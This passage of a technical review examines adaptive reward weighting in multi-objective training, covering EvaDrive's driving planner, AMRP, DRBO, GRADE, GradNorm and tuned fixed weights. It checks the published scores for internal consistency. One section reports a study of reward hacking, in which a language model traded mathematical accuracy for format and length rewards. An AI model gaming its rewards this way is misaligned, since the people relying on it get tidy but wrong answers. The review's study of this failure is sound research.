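$$L_{\text{generator}} = L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{diversity}} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big] + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

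The imitation term pulls the policy towards expert driving, and the diversity term penalises candidates that resemble each other. The KL term, scaled by λ, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. Even if all the weight went to one dimension, the imitation term would still pull the planner towards human driving, which is mostly safe and smooth.

### The result with jointly trained weights

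The table gives the NAVSIM scores for every set of weights that Jiao and colleagues compared, multiplied by 100.

| Weights | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained | 89.3 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 99.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 97.1 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 94.2 |
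| Aggressive | 98.7 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 94.9 |
| Comfort-focused | 99.0 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 94.0 |

Joint training scored lowest in every column. It lost 10.7 points to at-fault collisions, compared with 1.1 for balanced weights. A scene loses only half a point when the car hits a traffic cone or another static object, so more than 10.7% of scenes may have had a collision.

These results are poor. One of the baselines in *NAVSIM* uses no cameras, only the car's motion and whether it should turn. It scores 93.0 on avoiding at-fault collisions, higher than EvaDrive with jointly trained weights. The basic imitation planner that Jiao and colleagues started from also did better on all five subscores, with 97.8 on collisions, 95.2 on drivable area, 81.5 on progress, 94.0 on time to collision and 99.5 on comfort.

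Jiao and colleagues attribute the failure to an asymmetry in the loss landscape. They write that some dimensions need only "minor tweaks to comfort or progress metrics" to lower the loss, whereas safety needs complicated changes to the trajectory. Training therefore moved the weights in whatever direction made the loss easier to reduce, and the planner gradually lost essential qualities. They add that nothing in the optimisation ensured balanced attention across the dimensions. After this attempt, they set the weights by hand instead.

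The hand-set weights are uncertain because the paper lists them in two ways. The results table lists weights for safety, efficiency, comfort, ego progress and collision avoidance. The text assigns weights to the five NAVSIM subscores, and the numbers do not match those in the table.

| Configuration | Results table: safety, efficiency, comfort, ego progress, collision avoidance | Text: collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision, comfort |
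|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.2 each (with only four values printed) | 0.2 each |
| Aggressive | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Comfort-focused | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |

The results table and the text give different weights. In the conservative setting, the safety dimensions total 0.5 in the table and 0.8 in the text. In the aggressive setting, they total 0.3 and 0.4. With either set of figures, moving from conservative to aggressive weights cuts the safety total by a large share, but the points lost to collisions rise only from 0.9 to 1.3. The comfort score stays at 100 throughout, whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.4.

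### How well the explanation fits the scores

The safety scores fit the explanation. Collisions rose sharply, and the points lost rose from 1.5 to 9.9 for leaving the drivable area and from 3.8 to 11.8 for short time margins. Hand-set weights could vary a good deal without much effect on collisions, so the trained safety weights would have had to fall very low to do this much damage. That could have happened, because a softmax weight can keep shrinking as long as its dimension does worse than the average.

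The planner's comfort score of 91.7 is difficult to reconcile with the claim that training favoured comfort. A high comfort score is unusually easy to get. A car that only holds its speed and heading gets full marks, and the lowest score among the several dozen planners compared in *Driving on Registers* is 95.6. If the weight had moved to comfort, a score of 91.7 would mean that the planner got worse at the only objective it was still training for.

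Progress fell by 15.4 points, the largest drop of all. This seems to be even stronger evidence against the explanation, though a crash may also lower the progress score. The car that holds its speed and heading scores only 19.4 on progress, which would make sense if the evaluator gave no credit to a car that crashed or left the road. The published definitions do not mention such a rule.

The following estimates assume that the evaluator does work this way and that every lost collision point is a full failure. If the jointly trained planner's collisions and road departures happened in different scenes, 20.6% of scenes would get no credit for progress, and the average of 76.5 would mean 96% progress in the rest. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would mean 86%. With balanced weights, the corresponding figures are 94% and 93%. The jointly trained planner may therefore have made more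 progress than with balanced weights when it did not crash or leave the road, or clearly less.

The explanation fits best if the weight moved to progress alone. A planner that pushes ahead too hard would cause more collisions, leave smaller time margins and exceed acceleration limits, so safety and comfort would fall together. But this version requires the evaluator to withhold credit for progress after a crash, and it leaves out half of what Jiao and colleagues suggested about the easy dimensions.

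A more general training failure would also explain the scores. The generator learns from the critic's rewards rather than from the simulator, so it can drift towards trajectories that score well with the critic but badly in the simulator. Concentrated weights would make this easier, because the critic would need to be wrong on only one or two dimensions. Unstable training, or too high a learning rate for the weights, might also have made the planner worse. Any of these problems could lower all five subscores, even below the imitation planner's, without a systematic preference for easy dimensions.

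The table is not enough to establish collapse in either sense. Jiao and colleagues do not report the weights, which are needed to show weight collapse. Showing objective collapse would require evidence that the combined score improved while safety got worse, and they give no training curve for this run.

### Checking the arithmetic

The scores for the jointly trained planner cannot all be correct under the standard PDMS formula. The paper does not mention this, but a reader can check it from the printed subscores and the benchmark's weights of 5, 5 and 2, which *ReactDrive* (2026) still describes as the default.

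Averaged subscores do not reproduce the exact PDMS, as *PlanWAM* (2026) also notes, but they do set an upper limit. The multipliers for collisions and drivable area are never above 1, so multiplying by them cannot raise a scene's score. Progress therefore contributes at most its own average of 76.5, and time to collision at most 88.2. Comfort counts only in scenes where the car also avoids collisions and stays on the road, so its contribution cannot exceed the lowest of those three averages, which is 89.3. This gives

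$$\text{PDMS} \le \frac{5 \times 76.5 + 5 \times 88.2 + 2 \times 89.3}{12} = 83.5$$

The printed value is 87.2. The table applies the same calculation to every row.

| Weights | Highest possible PDMS | Printed PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained | 83.5 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Comfort-focused | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Two of the hand-set rows exceed their limits by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Rounding of the subscores could raise each limit by only about 0.05, so it does not explain the excess. The limit still seems sound. Human drivers on the benchmark cause no at-fault collisions and never leave the road, so their PDMS should equal their limit, and both are 94.8.

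Someone may have calculated the 87.2 by averaging the row's five subscores instead of applying the benchmark's formula. The plain average is 87.16, which rounds to 87.2. No other row's printed score matches its plain average. The balanced-weights row, for example, averages 97.1 but has a printed score of 94.2. The match could still be a coincidence.

If the subscores are right, the jointly trained planner's true PDMS would be at most 83.5, which is at least 10.7 points below the balanced planner instead of the reported 7.0. It could be as low as 63.3 if the failures happened in different scenes. If the PDMS is right, at least one subscore is wrong, and comparing the subscores with each other could be misleading. Either way, the jointly trained planner did much worse than the others, but the pattern across its subscores is weak evidence about the cause.

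Other results in the paper have similar problems. The main results table and the appendix both list a conservative and an aggressive planner with PDMS of 93.5 and 94.9, but the subscores differ. The conservative planner, for instance, scores 90.5 on progress in one table and 87.2 in the other. In a test that varied the number of candidates, the PDMS for 128 candidates is 1.1 points above the maximum its subscores allow. The main table also gives two rival planners identical scores on all five measures but different PDMS, 93.5 and 94.0.

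There is also some doubt about how EvaDrive chose the trajectories behind these scores. Its published procedure has the critic choose, but *Driving on Registers* lists the 94.9 among "best-of-N" results, in which the evaluator scores every candidate against the recorded scene and keeps the best one. It notes that this does not follow the benchmark's protocol, because a real car would not have those scores when it had to choose. Best-of-N selection raised the PDMS of two other planners in the same comparison by 3.0 and 2.8 points.

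If Jiao and colleagues also used best-of-N selection for the joint training run, the evaluator would pick a trajectory with a PDMS of zero only if all 64 candidates in that scene scored zero. The run's many collisions and road departures would then mean that the generator often proposed no usable trajectory. That would be mode collapse in its usual sense, in which a generator's outputs all become alike, and it would suggest a loss of variety as well as a wrong balance between objectives.

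### Which loss moved the weights

Jiao and colleagues say that they parameterised the weights and optimised them through training, but they do not give the starting weights, the learning rate or the function that kept the weights positive and summing to one. They also do not say which loss updated the weights. This is the most serious omission, because the generator's loss and the critic's loss can push the weights in opposite directions.

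The generator's loss falls when weight moves to dimensions on which the critic gives generated trajectories a high reward. The critic's updates, as the paper first defines them, lower *V*, which shifts weight to the dimensions where generated trajectories trail human ones by the most. That rule would help lagging dimensions, but the detailed critic loss in the appendix has the opposite sign. Minimising it as printed would raise the rewards for generated trajectories, lower those for human ones, and move weight to the dimensions where generated trajectories are furthest ahead of human ones or least far behind.

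The benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. The table uses the scores of the balanced planner and of human drivers, assuming that the critic's rewards roughly follow them. The paper does not make this comparison.

| Loss that updates the weights | Dimension that gains the most weight | Scores behind this |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's loss | Comfort | The planner's highest score, at 100 |
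| Critic's loss, as first defined | Time to collision | Planner 96.2, humans 100 |
| Critic's loss, as printed in the appendix | Progress | Planner 91.9, humans 87.5 |

Only the critic loss as printed moves the weight to progress, which is the result that best fits the collapse. But its sign is probably a misprint, because a critic trained that way would also train the generator to drive less like a human. Under the generator's loss, progress would be the first dimension to lose weight, because it has the lowest score of the five. It had the lowest score in the imitation planner too, while avoiding collisions had the second highest. *NAVSIM* also describes progress and staying within the drivable area as the most challenging parts of the benchmark. Progress may still be easy to improve with a small change to a trajectory, but that would not raise its weight if the weights follow the level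 of the scores.

These predictions are only a guide, because the critic's rewards change throughout training and may not stay close to the benchmark scores. The leading dimension can also change as the planner improves. A record of the weights over the 30 epochs would have shown which predictions, if any, were correct.

### Whether the result would repeat

Jiao and colleagues report one result for each set of weights and do not mention repeated runs. Three training runs of TransFuser, the baseline planner, differed only in random seed and gave a PDMS of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, a standard deviation of 0.56. The results for the four hand-set weightings differ by at most 1.4 points, so some of the differences, including the aggressive setting's lead over the balanced one, could be due to chance.

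The gap between joint training and the hand-set weights is far larger than that. If EvaDrive varies about as much as TransFuser, chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 7 points or more. But training the weights could make results depend much more on the starting point, since a small early lead for one dimension can grow. The collapse might then occur with only some seeds.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the joint training run. The closest driving experiment, by Leang and colleagues, found a slight benefit from jointly trained weights, but it combined two image-recognition losses and did not involve choosing a trajectory. The planner in *Driving on Registers* is closer to EvaDrive in that it also generates candidates and scores them separately on each aspect of driving. *Driving on Registers* fixed all the score weights at 1 during training, and its planner reached a PDMS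 of 93.7 without best-of-N selection. The planner chose shorter, less aggressive trajectories with the selection weights adjusted for the second version of the benchmark.

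## Adapting the weights towards lagging objectives

The planner in *Driving on Registers* drove well with fixed training weights, but a hard objective can collapse even when its weight stays fixed. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with three rewards, each with a fixed weight of 1: one for a correct answer, one for a required format and one for staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88.

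A possible remedy is to adapt the weights to favour lagging objectives. Whether this would protect safety depends on what counts as lagging.

### Why wrong answers earned so much

The format reward requires a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and nothing else. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where the program cuts the response off. During the collapse, responses became much shorter, and the most common kind was a wrong answer that met the format and length requirements.

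Yuan and colleagues give two causes. One, which they call profile aliasing, is that different reward vectors can have the same sum. A correct answer in the wrong format scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so GRPO does not favor the correct one. This tie probably came up often. Before training, one of their models, Qwen3-4B, answered 86.4% of MATH-500 benchmark problems correctly but followed the format on only 47.6%, so at least 38.8% of its responses were correct but badly formatted.

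A tie explains indifference to accuracy, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell. The length limit may account for the fall. Suppose a hard problem needs a long solution, which earns all 3 points if the model finishes it correctly and nothing if it runs out of room. A short, well-formatted guess earns 2 points even when it is wrong. Guessing then pays better whenever the chance of finishing correctly is below two thirds. In general, with weights *w* for accuracy, format and length, guessing pays when that chance is below

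$$\frac{w_{\text{format}} + w_{\text{length}}}{w_{\text{accuracy}} + w_{\text{format}} + w_{\text{length}}}$$

Untrained Qwen3-4B solved 26% of the AIME problems and 55% of those from AMC, an easier competition. Both rates are below two thirds, and both fell sharply after training with equal weights, to 7% and 34%. The calculation is crude, because an average obscures large differences between problems, but it suggests that equal weights rewarded tidiness too much relative to correctness.

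The other cause is shortcut lock-in. The model learns format and length sooner than correctness, and once it takes the shortcut in most responses, few correct ones remain to learn from. If attempts were independent, a model with an accuracy of 0.258 would produce no correct answer in 9% of groups of eight, and one with an accuracy of 0.090 would produce none in 47%. Raising the weight on accuracy has no effect in those groups, just as a larger collision penalty has no effect in a group without collisions. An adaptive rule therefore has to raise the weight on accuracy before the correct answers disappear.

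### Three signals of a lagging reward

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, calculates a priority for each reward from three signals. It needs the running average score μ_i of each reward, its standard deviation σ_i, and the latest change in its average, Δ_i. With μ̄ for the mean of the averages, the signals are

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p\,\Delta_i)$$

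where softplus(*x*) = log(1 + e^*x*), a smooth curve that is near zero for very negative *x* and close to *x* for large positive *x*. The shortfall signal *S_i* is high for a reward that scores below the others. The volatility signal *V_i* is high for one that varies widely relative to its average, and the progress signal *P_i* is high for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The method multiplies the three signals and rescales the results so that the *K* weights average 1:

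$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Suppose the average scores are 0.26 for accuracy and 0.90 for both format and length, so the mean is 0.687. With the default *k_s* = 5, the shortfall signal is softplus(2.13) = 2.245 for accuracy and softplus(−1.07) = 0.296 for the other two. If the other signals are equal, the weights are 2.37, 0.31 and 0.31. A correct answer in the wrong format now scores 2.69, and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.63. The threshold below which guessing is worthwhile falls from 0.67 to 0.21.

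For a pass-or-fail reward with average μ, the volatility signal measures shortfall a second time, because the ratio σ/μ equals √((1 − μ)/μ), which depends only on the average. If all three rewards in the example were pass-or-fail, including volatility would raise the accuracy weight to 2.65 and lower the other two to 0.17 each. The progress signal has little effect at the default settings. Each step moves the running average only a tenth of the way towards the latest batch, so a batch that scores 0.1 above the average lowers a reward's priority by less than 4%.

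### The comparison with fixed weights

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP against fixed weights and against two rules from *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). One rule gives more weight to rewards with low scores, and the other to rewards that have recently improved. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B after GRPO training, averaged over three sets of problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
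|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics, and training with AMRP made it better. But equal weights scored higher on the unweighted average of the three criteria (75.35 against 66.75), which is what training with equal weights aims to maximise. AMRP's advantage therefore depends on the judgment that accuracy matters more than format and length. Most people would share that judgment, but a designer who does could also have given accuracy a larger weight from the start.

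Three other runs have both higher accuracy than the equal-weight run and a higher plain average, which is what the equal-weight run was trained to maximize. A better policy therefore existed, and training with equal weights failed to find it. This is the best evidence in the table for lock-in, since a bad exchange rate alone would not stop training from finding the policy that scores highest under that rate.

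Yuan and colleagues tried only one unequal fixed setting. It doubled the weight on accuracy relative to the other rewards and raised accuracy by 8.4 points, but accuracy stayed below the untrained model's. In the worked example, AMRP's weights have a ratio of about 7.6 to 1. A run with weights fixed at that ratio would show whether the weights need to change during training or only need to be far enough apart, but the study does not include one.

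The training method mattered about as much as the weights. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 52.54 under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, and 54.34 under PPO. AMRP raised these to 57.24 and 57.79. Switching from GRPO to GDPO or PPO while keeping the weights equal therefore closed most of the gap that AMRP closed under GRPO. The collapse varied by model. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal fixed weights under GRPO raised average accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, and AMRP raised it to 18.60.

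These results come from single runs, and some of the differences look like noise. Removing the progress signal, which barely changes the weights, lowered AIME accuracy from 31.98 to 22.81. The AIME test has only 30 different problems, so nine points is about three problems. Each problem appears 32 times, but the model answers without random sampling, so the copies add little information. AMRP's advantage over equal weights under GRPO is too large to be explained by this noise. Across 12 configurations of AMRP's settings, average accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72, always far above the 37.53 for equal weights. But the published default was the best of the 12, so 60.72 is probably an optimistic estimate.

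In a test on answering questions from retrieved documents, AMRP beat equal weights on both criteria, so the result doesn't depend on which criterion matters more. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, correctness rose from 37.42 to 65.72 and citation quality from 81.00 to 85.39. The method is meant to prevent failures like one in which the documents named Rob Davies as the answer, but the model cited the right document and described the Department of Trade and Industry instead. On one of the two datasets, correctness rose from 14.83 to 65.33, but the automatic measure that graded the test had also supplied the reward, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the measure.

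AMRP gained only about half a point on open-ended requests, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards and safety training to future work, and a driving planner would face both.

### When a low score earns weight

The DRBO rule that favours low scores resembles AMRP's shortfall signal. *Mitigating Short Board Effect via Dynamic Reward Balancing in Multi-reward LLM Optimization*, an earlier version of the DRBO paper, states its aim as prioritising weaker metrics. The low-score rule was less dependable in the mathematics experiments. Under GDPO, it scored 42.96 on accuracy, almost ten points below equal fixed weights. Under PPO, it scored slightly higher on accuracy than equal weights, but only 2.40 on format.

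The most extreme version puts all the weight on the worst objective. It trains the policy to lower the combined loss while the weights move to raise it, which gives

$$\min_\theta\,\max_w \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\,\max_i L_i(\theta)$$

This is another form of the worst-dimension rule, usually called minimax. With the frozen losses from the earlier example, multiplying each weight by exp(+*L_i*) for ten steps gives safety 0.87 of the weight and comfort 0.02, the reverse of the result of joint training. Minimax shifts weight towards whichever objective has the highest loss, so that objective can't be neglected and the collapse can't happen in its original form. But like the rule that Ming and colleagues used, minimax keeps putting weight on an objective even when its loss cannot fall.

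A more important problem for safety is that, under minimax and the other low-score rules, the lowest score may belong to another objective. The imitation planner that Jiao and colleagues started from scored 97.8 on avoiding collisions and 81.5 on progress, its lowest subscore. AMRP's shortfall signal alone, applied to all five subscores, would give progress a weight of 1.47 and collisions 0.84. The rule would push the planner to drive faster even though more than 2% of its scenes involved an at-fault collision.

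A score of 97.8 is high compared with the other scores, but one collision in every fifty short scenes is far too many. AMRP lets a designer multiply each priority by a fixed prior, which would restore some of safety's importance, but the designer must choose that number by hand. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers instead compare each objective with its own required level.

*GRADE*, a driving method from 2026, compares each metric with a reference value and adjusts the weights separately in each scene. It uses them in a search that repeatedly improves a set of candidate trajectories. After an initial ranking, it calculates a weakness factor δ_i between 0 and 1 for each metric, which is the share of the best trajectories that fall below the reference value, with higher-ranked trajectories counting more. The new weights are

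$$w_i = \frac{(1+\delta_i)\,w_i^0}{\sum_k (1+\delta_k)\,w_k^0}$$

where *w_i*⁰ are the initial weights, which sum to one. Suppose these are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for progress and 0.2 for comfort. If all the best trajectories fall short on progress and none on the other two, progress rises to 0.46 and safety falls to 0.38. Whatever happens in the scene, the safety weight stays between 0.33 and 0.67. In general, no weight can fall below half its initial value or rise above twice that value, so this rule cannot produce weight collapse. It also cannot rescue an objective whose initial weight is far too small.

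The driving results were mixed. Adding the whole method to an existing planner raised its score on difficult scenes of the nuPlan benchmark from 65.08 to 67.49 when other traffic did not react to the car, and from 75.19 to 76.62 when it did. On the broader Val14 set, the score fell from 92.84 to 91.19 with non-reactive traffic and from 92.12 to 91.26 with reactive traffic. These figures cover the trajectory search and the adaptive weights together, so they don't show what the weights contributed.

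### When improvement or a large gradient earns weight

A rule that raises the weight of objectives that have recently improved may avoid the collapse, even though an easy objective improves first, gains weight and then improves faster. The easy objective stops improving once it is nearly perfect, and its weight should then fall. This may be why DRBO's improvement rule did well on mathematics under GRPO.

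The rule still neglected some objectives, though often not the hard one. Under PPO, accuracy was 49.57 and format was only 22.68. In the document task with the Llama model, correctness was slightly higher than with equal weights, but citation quality fell from 81.00 to 53.34. An objective that gets worse loses weight under this rule, which is the wrong response for a safety objective because nothing in the rule corrects the decline.

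GradNorm (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to balance gradients instead of scores. It measures each task's progress by dividing its current loss by its starting loss, then adjusts the weights so that tasks that have progressed less have larger gradients. For example, if one loss has fallen to 90% of its starting value and another to 30%, the slower task's target gradient is three times as large at the standard proportional setting. A separate loss trains the weights towards these targets, so shrinking the weight on a hard task has no benefit, and GradNorm avoids the incentive behind the collapse. However, it needs a gradient to balance, and in a batch without collisions it would have to raise the safety weight enormously to reach its target.

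In Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, an objective gains weight through its influence on the combined gradient. With *J_i* for the expected reward on objective *i*, the rule is

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\tau I_k}}$$

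Here τ is the step size, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. Each objective's influence is the squared length of its gradient plus the inner products of that gradient with the others. Lu and colleagues reason that a large gradient means the model still has much to learn on that objective.

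This rule could reproduce the collapse if safety has a small gradient and conflicts with progress. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1, the progress gradient has length 2, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their inner product is −1, so safety has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0 and progress has an influence of 4 − 1 = 3. If the gradients stayed the same and τ were 0.1, safety would have less than 5% of the weight after ten steps from equal weights.

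Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the step sizes add up to a finite total ℓ. Starting from equal weights, the bound is exp(2*KC*²ℓ), where *K* is the number of objectives and *C* is the largest possible gradient length. With three objectives and both *C* and ℓ equal to 1, the bound allows one weight to be about 403 times another. No weight can therefore be exactly zero, but an objective could still be seriously neglected.

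In their mathematics experiment, however, the easy objective lost weight. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to give correct, concise and clear solutions. The weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Conciseness improved quickly, then needed little further learning, while improving accuracy and clarity required similar changes to the model. Lu and colleagues also report better trade-offs than fixed weights on a coding task that rewarded correct database queries and resistance to malicious input. But two other models became less accurate whenever their answers got shorter, and their gains were limited. An adaptive rule helps least when the objectives conflict, because changing the weights cannot remove the trade-off.

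*APEX* (2026) combines gradient size, conflict and remaining room for improvement in one rule, and applies it to image generation. The four rewards measure legible text, human preference, freedom from visual defects and aesthetic quality. For objective *k*, the priority and weight are

$$\Psi_k = P_k^{\text{learn}} \times P_k^{\text{conflict}} \times P_k^{\text{need}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\Psi_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\Psi_j/\tau}}$$

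where τ is now the temperature of a softmax. The learning factor is the objective's share of the total gradient length. The conflict factor is 1 when an objective conflicts with none of the others and falls towards 0 as it conflicts with more of them. The need factor rises from 1 towards 2 as the score falls further below an estimated upper limit.

The conflict factor could work against safety. If safety conflicts equally with progress and comfort, and those two agree with each other, safety gets the lowest factor of the three. For instance, at a cosine of −0.5 between conflicting gradients, safety's factor is 0.5 and the others' are 0.75. The learning factor also favours an easy objective that has a large gradient, and legible text had consistently large gradients in the experiment. The softmax limits these effects, because at the default temperature of 1 no weight can be more than about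 7.4 times another. If legible text supplied 70% of the gradient length and the other three objectives supplied 10% each, with no conflict and a need factor of 1.1 for all, the weights would be 0.39 for text and 0.20 for each of the others.

Since the weights stay so even, much of the gain probably comes from another part of the method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. The baseline used equal fixed weights without this normalisation.

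| Training | Text accuracy | Human preference | Freedom from defects | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| *APEX* | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

*APEX* improved three scores but lost some text accuracy. Without normalisation, the adaptive weights still did better than the baseline, but the three visual-quality scores stagnated. The study did not test normalised rewards with equal fixed weights, which would have shown how much the adaptive weights added. In another test, keeping only the learning factor made training unstable, with sudden large changes in the policy. Like AMRP's mathematics results, these come from single runs.

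### How well tuned fixed weights do

Most of these comparisons use equal weights or a few hand-picked settings as the baseline, and that baseline may be too weak. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised multi-task methods with fixed weights on a range of language and vision tasks. Well-chosen fixed weights matched the specialised methods on both training losses and performance on new data. Results depended heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, and Xin and colleagues warn that poorly tuned baselines can make a new method look better than it is.

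Even the plain sum of the losses can match or beat complex multi-task optimisers when it is combined with standard ways to stabilise training and prevent overfitting, as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. Their analysis suggests that many of those optimisers may work partly by preventing overfitting, which designers can do with less computation in other ways. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that methods that compute a separate gradient for each task need much more memory, but that tuning fixed weights takes more computation as the number of tasks grows.

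Kirchdorfer and colleagues obtained a more mixed result in a benchmark where they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives the average percentage loss of performance relative to a separate network for each task, so negative numbers are gains. Dynamic weight averaging gives more weight to tasks whose losses are falling slowly, so it is the closest of these methods to a rule that favours lagging objectives. The last column is their own method, a softmax of inverse losses.

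| Dataset and network | Tuned fixed weights | Equal weights | Dynamic weight averaging | Softmax of inverse losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, SegNet | 1.9 | 59.9 | 69.6 | 4.4 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| NYUv2, SegNet | −5.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | −2.3 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-50 | −9.7 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −9.8 |
| NYUv2, ResNet-101 | −12.5 | −10.1 | −9.8 | −12.3 |
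| CelebA, ResNet-18 | Not reported | −2.4 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

Tuned fixed weights were clearly best on the small SegNet networks. On the larger networks, they did about as well as the inverse-loss method on NYUv2 and worse on Cityscapes, though the ResNet-101 results on Cityscapes varied so much between runs that the difference for that network is uncertain. Dynamic weight averaging was never much better than equal weights and was once much worse.

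The best fixed weights on Cityscapes were 0.02 for labelling the image and 0.98 for estimating depth, which a search in steps of 0.1 would miss. On NYUv2, a search over 36 sets of weights and three learning rates took 108 runs, and only three did better than separate networks. CelebA has 40 tasks, too many for a grid search, and none of 50 random sets of weights beat equal weights. *AutoScale* (2025) still describes finding good fixed weights efficiently as a major open problem, and proposes a way to find them within a single training run.

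The inverse-loss method did well by giving more weight to low losses, which is the opposite of raising the weight on a lagging objective. This worked because the losses were in different units. A rule that gives more weight to high losses would have pushed the Cityscapes weights away from their best values. The methods also differed less in larger networks. On NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst method was 13.0 points with SegNet and 3.1 with ResNet-101.

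### Whether this holds for reinforcement learning

Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, and the plain sum did well there too. But they studied multi-task learning, where one policy learns several separate tasks. A policy that can tell its tasks apart may eventually do all of them well, whereas safety and progress often compete within a single trajectory.

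There is also good reason to expect adaptive rules to help more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In supervised learning the training data stay the same, so the model keeps seeing examples of a neglected task and can learn it later. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, and correct answers to a neglected task can become too rare to learn from. The weights that work best late in training may then work poorly at the start, so adapting them would help.

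Lu and colleagues present their experiments as support for adaptive weights, but the experiments give some evidence against them. They ran fixed weights in two experiments with the same model and problems, and compared the influence rule with fixed weights only in the second. For that experiment they changed the learning-rate schedule and in effect switched off clipping. The table compares the influence rule with the fixed setting that looked best in the first experiment.

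| Training method | Weights | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Influence rule | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| GRPO | Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | Influence rule | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, equal | 79.8% | 872 | 0.994 |
| RLOO | Influence rule | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |
| RLOO | Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.0% | 565 | 0.967 |

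The fixed weights, listed in the order accuracy, conciseness and clarity, do about as well as the influence rule or better. (REINFORCE and RLOO are two other policy-gradient methods.) Choosing the best of three fixed settings after seeing the results favours the fixed weights, and the two experiments also differ in other ways. Even so, training settings seem to have mattered as much as whether the weights changed during training, as Xin and colleagues found in supervised learning.

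The first experiment also allows a rough estimate of the noise. Its adaptive method multiplied the whole reward by a common factor, which was larger after a step found a new best trade-off. Standard GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the method should have had almost no effect. Yet the results under GRPO differed from those with fixed weights by up to 1.8 percentage points in accuracy and about 80 tokens in length. If Lu and colleagues used standard GRPO, differences of that size can arise by chance.

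The evidence against equal fixed weights in reinforcement learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence against tuned ones. A fair test would give fixed weights the same tuning effort as the adaptive rule, include weight ratios as large as those the rule reaches, and repeat each run with several random seeds. It could also train a new model from the start with weights fixed at the adaptive rule's averages. If these fixed weights did as well as the adaptive rule, the rule would be useful mainly as an efficient way to find good fixed weights. If they did worse, the timing of the changes would matter, as the lock-in explanation predicts.

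## Learning the weights from human judgments and demonstrations

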